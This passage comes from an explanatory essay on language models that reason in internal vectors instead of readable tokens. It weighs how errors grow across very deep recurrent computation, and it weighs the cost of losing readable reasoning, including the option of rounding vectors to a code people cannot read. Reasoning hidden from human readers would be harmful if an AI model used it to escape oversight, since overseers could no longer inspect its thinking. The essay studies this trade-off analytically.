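Over the next year or two, models that keep tokens but do more computation between them seem more likely than models that do without tokens. Recurrent depth fits existing training methods, and lowering perplexity increases reasoning within a forward pass even if nobody aims for it. Developers who switched to long stretches of vector feedback would have to give up parallel training on text or find a workaround, and they would also lose readable reasoning.

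### How much depends on stability

Small errors could matter much more if developers increase the depth further. The table shows how much an error would grow over the longest stretch without a readable token if each layer enlarged it by 0.01 per cent.

| System | Layers in the stretch | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical leading model | About 100 | 1.01 times |
| Astra, if GPT-4 had about 100 layers | At most about 200 | 1.02 times |
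| Zou and colleagues' largest agent, with 256 latent steps through 40 layers | About 10,000 | 2.8 times |
| Longest runs of Equilibrium Reasoners | About 43,000 | 74 times |
| Network that Vegesna and Dahal propose | 10 million | More than 10⁴⁰⁰ times |

Nobody has published a growth rate for Astra, so the rate here is hypothetical. Even 1 per cent per layer would multiply an error by about 7 over 200 layers. But models with around 100 layers work, and doubling that depth is a modest extrapolation. Developers can probably manage stability as a technical problem, so whether to build a model like Astra depends mainly on cost, training and the value of readable reasoning.

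At 10,000 layers or more, a design might not work at all unless it is stable. But a model could be stable without reasoning in words. The Sudoku networks stayed accurate over 43,000 layers because training had made them reduce their errors instead of enlarging them, and a developer could also periodically round a model's vectors to a code that people can't read. Stability could determine how long a model can run before its errors need to be cleaned up. Whether the clean-up produces readable text depends on how much developers, customers and governments are willing to give up for it.
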